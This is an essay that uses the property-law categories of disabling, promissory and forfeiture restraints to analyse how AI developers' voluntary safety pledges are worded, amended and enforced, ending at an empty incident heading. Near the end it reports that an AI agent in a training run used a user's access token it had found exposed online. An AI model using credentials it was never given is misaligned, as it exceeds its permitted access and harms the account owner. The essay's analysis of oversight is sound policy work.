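# Disabling, promissory and forfeiture enforcement of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

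## The three forms of restraint, and how they carry over to AI safety pledges

A safety pledge is a voluntary public commitment by a company that develops AI. The company typically commits not to do something, such as train a larger model or release one it has already built, if a stated condition is met, such as a test showing that the model can help a novice make a weapon. The pledge's value depends on what happens if the company tries to go ahead anyway. The attempt might fail, or it might succeed but leave the company owing somebody money or make it lose a right it would rather have kept.

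When someone sells or gives away land and tries to stop the new owner from transferring it, American property lawyers call the restriction a restraint on alienation. They divide these restraints into three kinds. A disabling restraint withholds the power to transfer, a promissory restraint is a promise not to transfer, and a forfeiture restraint ends the owner's rights if the owner transfers. This distinction is useful for drafting or judging safety pledges because it separates preventing an act from attaching consequences to it. The comparison is only an analogy, since the property rules do not govern safety pledges or determine their validity.

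### One field and one forbidden sale

Suppose Ann sells Ben a field on terms that rule out resale while she is alive. Three years later, Ben signs a deed to Carla, who pays him and takes possession. Who owns the field that evening, and who owns it a year later?

If the restraint is disabling (and valid, which it often is not), the answer is Ben both times. Ben never had the power to sell, so the deed to Carla transfers nothing, however long the sheep graze there. The transfer fails without any lawsuit, though a court may have to confirm that before Carla will leave. Online summaries often wrongly describe this form as the original seller's right to sue and block the transfer. Meier and Ryan (2016), in *Aggregate Alienability*, found that the restrained owner, not the original seller, most often goes to court, asking a judge to declare the restraint void.

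Under a promissory restraint, Carla owns the field that evening and still owns it a year later, but Ben has broken a promise and Ann can sue for damages. If Ann hears of the sale beforehand, she may be able to stop it. Courts have occasionally granted an injunction in such cases, ordering the owner not to sell, with penalties for contempt if he does. Meier and Ryan point out that the promise then works much like a disabling restraint.

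A promissory restraint is a covenant, a binding undertaking about conduct. Some online accounts confuse it with a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay a sum of money. *The Minority Doctrine Concerning Direct Restraints on Alienation* (Bernhard, 1959) places the covenant either in the deed or in a separate contract, which makes it the easiest of the three forms to apply outside land law.

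Forfeiture can be automatic or elective. In the automatic version, Ben holds a fee simple determinable, which is full ownership that ends by itself when a stated event occurs. When Ben signs the deed to Carla, title goes straight back to Ann, or to a third person if the original terms named one. In the elective version, Ben holds a fee simple subject to a condition subsequent. The sale gives Ann a right to take the field back, but Carla owns it until Ann exercises that right. According to Meier and Ryan, landlords like the elective version because they can consent to a transfer by doing nothing.

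In *Smallwood v. Little* (2026), the Idaho Supreme Court quotes a 1944 definition from the first Restatement of Property that includes all of these effects. (The Restatements are summaries of American case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, which courts often adopt but don't have to.) The definition says a restraint on alienation is an attempt to make a later transfer void, to make the person who transfers liable in contract, or "to terminate or subject to termination" the interest in the land. The last phrase covers both versions of forfeiture.

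A forfeiture can take effect automatically in law and still take years to enforce. In *Alby v. Banc One Financial* (2006), a couple had sold part of the family farm to their niece and her husband for $15,000, when it was worth $100,000. Title was to revert automatically, without a further decision by a court or any party, if anyone mortgaged the land during the sellers' lifetimes. The buyers mortgaged it in February 1999, for $92,000, and again a month later. They defaulted, and a bank bought the land at the foreclosure sale in 2000. Susan Alby, one of the sellers and by then a widow, sued in 2002. She lost in the trial court, won on appeal, and got a final ruling from the Washington Supreme Court that the land was hers in February 2006, almost seven years after the first mortgage.

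The U.S. Supreme Court does permit promissory restraints, and a drafter who believed otherwise would give up on promises altogether. The mistake probably comes from *Barrows v. Jackson* (1953). Homeowners in a Los Angeles neighbourhood had covenanted that nobody who was not white would use or occupy their property. One of them sold without putting the restriction in the deed and let non-white occupants move in, and her neighbours sued her for $11,600. The Court had already barred courts from enforcing such covenants against Black buyers in *Shelley v. Kraemer*. In *Barrows*, it also barred damages against the seller, reasoning that a state court awarding them would deny non-white buyers the equal protection of the laws.

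The holding therefore concerns race and the Fourteenth Amendment and does not cover promises not to sell in general. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly excluded restraints on sale from consideration because California courts had long refused to enforce agreements against selling land to members of a racial group, which left only the covenant on use and occupancy in dispute. Trombadore's law review note *Constitutional Law* (1953) reports the decision in the same narrow terms. The Court has since treated promises not to resell as potentially valid contracts. In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), a dispute over printer cartridges, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a seller's no-resale terms "may have been clear and enforceable under contract law", even though the seller could not enforce them through its patents.

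### Which restraints courts uphold

Meier and Ryan find that courts usually reject disabling restraints and are more likely to uphold promissory and forfeiture restraints, though there are many exceptions. The first Restatement ruled out all disabling restraints on full ownership. The second, from 1983, allowed limited exceptions for those that leave some way to transfer the property, such as with a third party's consent.

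Courts are least willing to enforce the disabling restraint, the strongest of the three forms, mostly because it keeps land from changing hands. The owner cannot get rid of the property at all, and at death it passes to heirs who are in the same position. Under a promissory restraint, a buyer still gets good title if the owner breaks the promise, and under a forfeiture restraint the land passes to someone else. It is also unclear who could complain about a forbidden sale. Ann sold the field and kept no interest in it, so if Ben's sale to Carla is void, the land goes back to Ben and Ann gains nothing. In 1975 the Oklahoma Supreme Court gave this as a reason for voiding such restraints. Ben could also take Carla's money and then rely on the restraint to deny the sale, or use it to keep creditors off the land.

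Meier and Ryan also cite the second Restatement's observation that people are less likely to defy a forfeiture restraint than a disabling one. Someone who attempts a void sale still has the land afterwards, whereas triggering a forfeiture means losing it. A disabling restraint may therefore do nothing to discourage attempts, which is fine as long as it really does make the act impossible.

A restraint's validity depends only partly on its form. Courts are more willing to uphold a restraint that is partial, short or part of a commercial bargain, and they nearly always uphold a landlord's restraint on a tenant. Forfeiture triggered by a sale is much more doubtful when the seller owns the land outright than when the seller holds it only for life. Promises can also be too broad. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, gives the example of a prohibited promissory restraint in which a buyer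 merely promises never to transfer the property without the seller's written consent.

The third Restatement, published in 2000, drops the three-way split. Under its section 3.4, a direct restraint is invalid if it is unreasonable, which a court decides by weighing the restraint's usefulness against the harm of enforcing it. Useful purposes can include keeping land in a family, preserving affordable housing, conservation and charity. Harms include interference with the market in land, lost chances to improve or redevelop it, and owners being unable to move. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, reported that South Carolina's highest court relied on the section when it refused to enforce a tenant's right of first refusal. Idaho adopted the section in January 2026. Judges still use the older categories, and Meier and Ryan report that scholars generally think the new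 test restates the old law more than it changes it.

Two courts weighed restraints meant to keep farmland in the family in this way and reached opposite results. In Idaho, a mother's 310 acres went to her three children in 1993 under deeds providing that each child and the child's heirs "cannot and shall not sell, trade, convey or encumber" the land, except to the siblings or the siblings' heirs. Read literally, the deeds allowed an owner to pass land to a nephew but not to a daughter. The owners largely ignored the restriction and passed land to spouses and children for years, until some of them asked a court to clear their titles. The Idaho Supreme Court held the restraint unreasonable. The restraint did not serve its apparent purpose, because an owner could sell to a cousin, who could then sell to anyone. It also ruled out mortgages and leases, and a farmer can hardly run a farm without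 them.

The Washington Supreme Court upheld the Albys' clause, which barred only mortgages and other encumbrances, lasted no longer than the sellers' lives, and came with a very large discount. Four justices dissented. Chief Justice Alexander, writing for three of them, thought the discount was a favour to a niece, so nobody had paid for the restraint. Justice Chambers objected to the balancing test because, if every contested restraint needs a hearing, nobody can tell in advance which ones are valid. Chambers would have struck down any automatic reverter triggered by a transfer once the buyer had paid in full and recorded the deed. The complaint about unpredictability is fair, since the family in the Idaho litigation lived with its clause for about thirty years before learning that it was void.

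The Idaho wording is also unclear about which form of restraint it imposes. "Cannot" suggests a disabling restraint, "shall not" suggests a promise, and the opening words, "subject to the express condition", suggest forfeiture. The clause does not specify what follows from a breach. The court could void it without deciding which form it took, but a court asked to enforce it would have had to decide.

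### A veto or a price

A promise not to sell can leave Ben in two different positions, depending on what a court will do about it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the standard terms. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, and the holder may refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may override the right by paying a sum that the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Some rights are inalienable, which means the law forbids even a willing holder to sell them.

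The effect of Ben's promise to Ann not to sell depends on her remedy, even when the wording is the same. Suppose the sale to Carla would earn Ben $50,000, and a court would value Ann's loss at $10,000. If damages are Ann's only remedy, Ben sells, pays her $10,000 and keeps $40,000. If she can get an injunction, Ben needs her agreement to sell, and she can ask for most of the $50,000 or refuse any sum because she likes the view.

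The other forms fit this scheme less neatly, and Calabresi and Melamed warned that their categories overlap. A disabling restraint that Ann can waive gives her a veto. If nobody can waive it, nobody can give Ben the power to sell, which comes close to inalienability. Forfeiture resembles a price, except that the parties set it beforehand and it is the whole field, so Ben will hardly ever choose to sell. If the forfeiture is elective, Ann can also bargain after the sale by agreeing, for a fee, to let the new owner keep the field.

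The prospect of paying damages can restrain a party from breaking a promise. In *Barrows*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that damages would coerce the owner into continuing to discriminate, and that later sellers would either refuse non-white buyers or charge them more to cover the risk. The strength of this restraint depends on the size of the damages relative to the gain from the act, which may be very large for an AI developer. Damages would also ordinarily be based on the loss to whoever received the promise, but an unsafe model may injure other people instead.

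### From transferring land to training and releasing models

A deed is a legal act that transfers title only because courts recognise the transfer, so a court can cancel its effect completely by withholding recognition. Training a model is physical work done on machines, and a rule declaring the training void would leave the finished model on the developer's disks. Some of a developer's acts are legal acts and can be void in the way a deed can, such as a contract to rent computing power that an officer had no authority to sign. But an engineer with a password can use the machines without any legal right to them. A disabling restraint on training or release therefore has to withhold the practical means, which a written rule cannot do alone.

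Pledges restrain four acts in particular, and these differ in what a breach leaves behind.

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large training run takes weeks or months, so there is time to interrupt it. After the run ends, the developer can destroy the model only while the developer controls every copy.

Internal use means running a model inside the company before any release, including for tests and research. The company can stop at any time, but it keeps whatever code and findings the model has already produced, and outsiders may never learn about the use.

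In a hosted release, customers use the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access later, though it cannot take back the answers people already have.

A weights release publishes the numbers themselves for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies.

If a developer breaks a promissory restraint by releasing a model's weights, someone may collect damages, but the weights stay public. Forfeiture can't undo the release either, and the analogy with land is weakest here. Ann's remedy works because Ben forfeits the field he misused, so she gets it back. A developer that publishes weights can forfeit a licence or a block of shares, but the weights remain public. The problem is less severe for a hosted release, because an order that arrives after a year can still end the service, though it can't reverse the harm already done.

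The cartridge case is the closest the law of restraints comes to this problem. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at about 20 percent off to customers who signed a contract to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. It also fitted each discounted cartridge with a microchip that blocked reuse, so the same object carried both a promissory restraint and a technical disabling restraint. Other companies acquired the empties, found ways around the chip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. They had signed nothing, so the contract did not bind them, and when Lexmark turned to its patents, the U.S. Supreme Court held that its patent rights in each cartridge had ended with the sale. Anyone who downloads published weights is in much the same position as the refillers with respect to the developer's own pledge. Restraints on land are easier to police because deeds are publicly recorded,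 which gave the bank in *Alby* notice of the reverter. Copied files have no comparable public register.

Ann could restrain Ben because she owned the field and sold him less than full ownership of it, but nobody sold an AI developer its ability to train models. The developer restrains itself, often in a statement addressed to the world at large, and it may be hard to name anyone who holds a right against it. If anybody is to hold a veto or collect a price, the pledge has to give them that right, because land law does not.

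Meier and Ryan argue that courts uphold some restraints because owners would otherwise refuse to part with land. A landlord who could not control subletting, for example, might not let at all. On their account, enforcement encourages the transaction that creates the restraint. But a safety pledge binds the developer that makes it, so the prospect of strict enforcement gives the developer a reason to pledge less, or in vaguer words, unless it gets something in return that it values more than its freedom to act.

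## Reading a pledge: what it forbids and who can withdraw it

A developer that wants to keep its freedom can word a pledge too loosely to enforce, or word it strictly but keep the power to change it later. Readers can easily miss either tactic in a twenty-page document that repeats the word "commit", so it helps to ask the same five questions about every pledge before considering remedies.

1. Which act does it forbid? Look for something the developer has agreed not to do, such as train a model, run it internally, host it or publish its weights. Many pledges contain only duties to test or report, and a developer can perform all of those and still release the model.
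2. On what condition? Find the fact that brings the restriction into force, and check for a second condition elsewhere in the text that lifts it again.
3. To whom does the developer owe it? Look for a named person or body that holds a right under the text, as Ann did under Ben's promise.
4. Who can amend it, and with what notice? If the developer can amend the text alone and on the same day, the restriction lasts only as long as the developer wants it to.
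5. What follows from a breach? If the text is silent, any consequence has to come from outside it, from a statute or from bad publicity.

### Pledges made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, security for model weights, watermarking and public reporting, and none forbids a release. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for instance, the companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find what harm it can do. A company that red-teams its model, finds something alarming and releases it anyway has done what that phrase requires.

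The commitments are also narrow in scope. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company one step behind the leader could claim indefinitely that this wording doesn't cover its models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September text instead set the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues, which is weaker than promising that they will. Still, nobody has formally withdrawn the commitments, even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

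The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, come much closer to a restraint. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. That wording covers training as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds after making the promise, so it decides how strict the promise is. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

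On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the operative words, under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

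These are duties to set up oversight, and none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model if the auditor reports that the controls have failed, although the company should make sure the problem is fixed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls that reference vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

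The accord had no deadlines until December 2026, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. (The December list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Both are Elon Musk's companies.) By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and to "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The new deadlines are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but a company could meet them all before an auditor has examined any of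 its models.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own frameworks, which restrict particular acts. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

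A second condition, though, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without mitigation. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company body must approve the safety case before general release. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

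| Pledge | Act forbidden | Condition | Owed to | Who can amend, and notice | Stated result of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None; duties to test, secure and report | Mostly models beyond the existing frontier | Nobody named as holding a right | Each company; no notice period | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developing or deploying a model | Risk stays above the company's own threshold | Nobody named | Each company sets its thresholds | None |
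| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Deployment at High; further development at Critical | Required safeguards missing | Nobody named | OpenAI; public notice if it relaxes safeguards because of a rival | None |
| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | General release | No approved safety case | Nobody named | Google | None |
| Anthropic policy, version 3.0, 2026 | Development and deployment, in two scenarios | Anthropic clearly ahead, or all close rivals careful | Nobody named | Anthropic's board; publication by the effective date | Internal investigation and correction |
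| White House Accord, 2026 | None; duty to set up four layers of control | Company trains and deploys frontier models | Nobody named; the President also signed | No procedure | None announced |

The frameworks forbid more than the White House texts do, but each company can amend its own. Anthropic's policy illustrates this best because it has the longest record of amendments.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

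Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a more capable model before it could put the matching safeguards in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an exchange in which a sceptic called the conditions for a pause unclear and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this sentence was in large bold type on the second page.

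Anthropic's RSP allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances from the start, and Williams and Freund describe how those circumstances widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved this right for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

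Smaller amendments followed. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Hubinger had cited what appears to be the same commitment as part of the reason to believe in a pause. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question, which may well have been a sound reason. But Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself, and that fell due the same month, when it activated its level 3 safeguards.

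Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its unconditional commitments include keeping protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as level 3. Anthropic moved the stronger security needed against the most capable state hackers to its recommendations for the industry.

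Anthropic replaced the old restriction with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that the company describes as public but not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover released models and some that Anthropic uses only internally, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals are creating the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

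A conditional promise to delay remains in an appendix on competitors. It depends on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their overall standard. If only one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

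Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover a race in which it has no clear lead and at least one serious rival is careless, which is probably when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself which scenario it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic's (2026) version history lists three revisions within about the next three months, none of which restored the general promise to pause. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it could have done without any policy. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined how Anthropic updates its risk assessments between reports.

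### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

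In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) described two more practical difficulties. Its tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, where more powerful models appeared before long laboratory studies had finished. Some safeguards it had expected to need also looked impossible for one company to put in place. According to a RAND report, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely need government help.

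Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They accept the collective action problem, and they see a perverse incentive in the old policy, because a company that faces an expensive halt if it crosses a threshold has reason not to declare that it has crossed one. Strict enforcement creates a similar problem in drafting, where the company softens its wording instead of its findings. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break or argue its way around.

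Williams and Freund still have substantial concerns. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that the pledge is gone, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny that a candid Risk Report will not. Other companies may cite the change when weakening their own commitments. Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work, and it must get outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

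The critics quoted by thezvi object more to the policy's history than to the new text. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, said its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. On this account, a promise that turned out to be revisable won Anthropic goodwill and gave some of its staff social licence to work there. Habryka also thought the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should answer for it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still carry weight because outsiders can verify more of them.

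People disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the old pledge than about who should bear the consequences of its having made one. Whether a pause would change what rivals do is a harder question. Anthropic assumes that they would carry on regardless. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred action on the collective problem. Nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence either way. It seems clear that any developer that believes it is more careful than its competitors could make Anthropic's argument, and most developers probably believe this. A developer that means its pledge to depend on what its rivals do should put that condition in the main clause from the first day, so that nobody mistakes it for an escape clause.

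### When a promise is illusory

In contract law, an illusory promise is a statement that looks like a promise but leaves the speaker free to do as it likes. It binds nobody, and it can't serve as consideration, which is what each side must normally give or promise in exchange for the other's promise to form a contract.

*Strong v. Sheffield*, which New York's highest court decided in 1895, is the classic example. A creditor got his debtor's wife to guarantee a debt, and in return said he would hold the note until he wanted his money. He waited about two years before demanding payment, but the court held that the wife owed nothing because he had never promised to wait.

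Two later cases show how much discretion a promisor can keep. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he obtained leases satisfactory to him. The California Supreme Court held that the promise was binding because he had to judge the leases in good faith. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), an employer promised to arbitrate disputes with its staff but reserved the right to change the scheme. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the promise because changes needed ten days' notice and could not affect disputes the employer already knew about.

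Anthropic's appendix on competitors would probably pass the test in *Mattei*. The company decides whether it has a significant lead, but a court could ask whether it decided honestly. The amendment clause is weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it need not give any advance notice. Nothing exempts a model already in training from a change in the rules.

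A more basic difficulty is that the public gives a developer nothing in exchange for a safety pledge, whereas the employees in *Halliburton* kept working under the scheme. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) also concerned employees, whom a telephone company had promised job security for as long as its business plan allowed. The California Supreme Court let the company end that policy after a reasonable time and on reasonable notice, provided it left vested benefits intact. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration if its maker should have expected people to rely on it and they reasonably did. But it is hard to call reliance reasonable when a developer describes its pledge, as Anthropic does, as a "living document" that it will keep revising.

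A pledge that its maker may rewrite at will fits none of the three forms of restraint. It is not disabling, because the developer keeps the power to act and needs only a board meeting to permit itself to use it. It brings no forfeiture, because the developer puts no right at risk. It is not promissory in any useful sense, because the developer can cancel the duty before it applies and no other party can hold the developer to it. The developer still has a reason not to lie about which version is in force, and some statutes now give published frameworks legal effect, but those consequences come from outside the pledge.

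A drafter can fix most of this in the amendment clause. The notice period has to end after the planned date of the act it is meant to restrain. Ten days' notice does little against a release planned for next month, but six months' notice would hold that release to the old rules. The clause can also keep the old rules in force for any model whose training has already begun, or require the consent of a named outsider, who would then have a veto like Ann's over Ben's field.

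### What companies did after signing in 2023

The White House commitments provide a rough check on how companies behave when breaking a pledge carries no sanction. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 signatories on all of them. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. They searched the companies' documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more.

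The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed early tended to score higher. Scores for securing model weights were especially low, averaging 17 percent. The 16 companies together earned about eight of 48 possible points on that commitment's three indicators, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any.

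A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its word. The companies had promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights. The weight-security commitment was also a poor fit for some signatories, which hardly develop models. The 17 percent figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders couldn't tell how secure the weights were, but only weak evidence that security was bad.

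The high scores need the same caution. A company earns the point for publishing a description of its safety team, even if it ignores the team's advice. A high score also doesn't show that a company acted because of the pledge, since it might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, suit the kind of company that signs, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

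### Why competition wears down a pledge without sanctions

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied pledges with a model from evolutionary game theory. Developers in such a model tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more, rather than working out an ideal strategy, and the researchers see which behaviour spreads. In the underlying game, two developers race for a prize. A careless developer moves faster than a careful one by skipping safety precautions, but may cause a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

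To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100 and a careful developer needs ten rounds to reach it. A careless developer is 1.5 times as fast but faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. The costs and earnings along the way are small enough to ignore.

| Expected earnings per round | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 5 | 0 |
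| Careless developer | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Two careful developers share the prize and earn 50 each over ten rounds, or 5 a round. A careless developer facing a careful one finishes in under seven rounds and keeps the whole prize half the time, averaging 7.5 a round. A developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careless developers earn less than two careful ones.

More generally, let *s* be the careless developer's relative speed and *p* the probability of disaster. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But in a population split evenly between the two types, careless developers still earn more on average until *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all developers would do better if everyone were careful, but competition favors carelessness.

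Signing a pledge does not change the payoffs in the table. A developer that signs and then cuts corners still earns 7.5 against one that keeps its word, so corner-cutting spreads among the signatories. A sanction reduces what a signatory earns by cutting corners. In this example, a penalty above 2.5 a round is enough to keep a signatory careful if its rival is careful, but the penalty must exceed 3.75 if the rival is careless. A promise to be careful only alongside careful rivals therefore takes a smaller penalty to enforce, which is a better justification for the competitor clauses than evasion. But under such a clause, one careless developer releases all the others.

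Han and colleagues found that letting developers choose whether to sign a pledge, and sanctioning those that signed and broke it, led to good outcomes for society in all the short-race scenarios they considered. This held whether peers or an institution imposed the sanction. Punishing all risky behaviour, including by developers that had not signed, could do harm where the danger was low and faster progress would have benefited everyone.

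The real race is more complicated than the model, and the stakes make an effective sanction hard to impose. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Critical headlines are a small penalty by comparison. Even a large penalty has no effect if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept its word, as is the case with the security of model weights.

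## Setting the trigger, the verifier and the deadline

Susan Alby was able to recover her farmland almost seven years after the forbidden mortgage because the land was still there. Enforcement of a safety pledge can rarely wait that long. Whatever form the restraint takes, someone has to notice that the trigger condition has been met, confirm it, and carry out the stop before the harm becomes permanent.

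### The timing condition

Let *D* be the time it takes to detect the trigger, *J* the time the verifier takes to judge the evidence, *S* the time it takes to carry out the stop, and *H* the time until nobody can undo the harm. *D* and *H* both start when the trigger comes true, even if nobody has noticed yet. A restraint can prevent the harm only if

*D* + *J* + *S* < *H*

A restraint that misses this deadline won't stop the act, though it may still discourage a developer that expects to be penalized for a breach. If a court takes three weeks to hear an urgent request, its order can interrupt a training run with two months to go, but it will come too late to stop an upload that takes an afternoon.

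*H* is usually longest for a training run, since the developer can delete the weights months later if nobody else has a copy. But a model can affect the outside world during training, because developers now train models partly on tasks that involve using software tools. OpenAI reported that in May 2026 an agent (a model working through a task by itself) in one of its training runs needed a missing file. The agent tried to find it on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with a user's access token that it had found exposed online. Deleting the weights afterwards would not undo that use of the token.

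For internal use, *H* depends on what the model can reach. There is plenty of time if the model only writes text for one researcher to read, but a model that runs code on a network may get into other people's computers within days or hours, and the developer then no longer controls what needs to be undone.

In a hosted release, the developer can shut off the service in minutes, so *S* is very small. But *H* lasts only until the first customer obtains a dangerous answer, which could happen on launch day. Filters and monitoring help mostly by lengthening *H*.

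*H* is practically zero after a weights release, so detection, judgment and the stop all have to come before the upload. A drafter can ensure this by reversing the default, so that the developer may not publish until the verifier has confirmed in writing that the trigger has not occurred. A slow verifier then delays the release, whereas the usual wording lets the release go ahead unless someone objects in time. The reversed default also suits a hosted release or the start of a training run. It suits internal use less well, because somebody has to run the model to test it, and in July 2026 a test went badly wrong.

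### The Hugging Face incident

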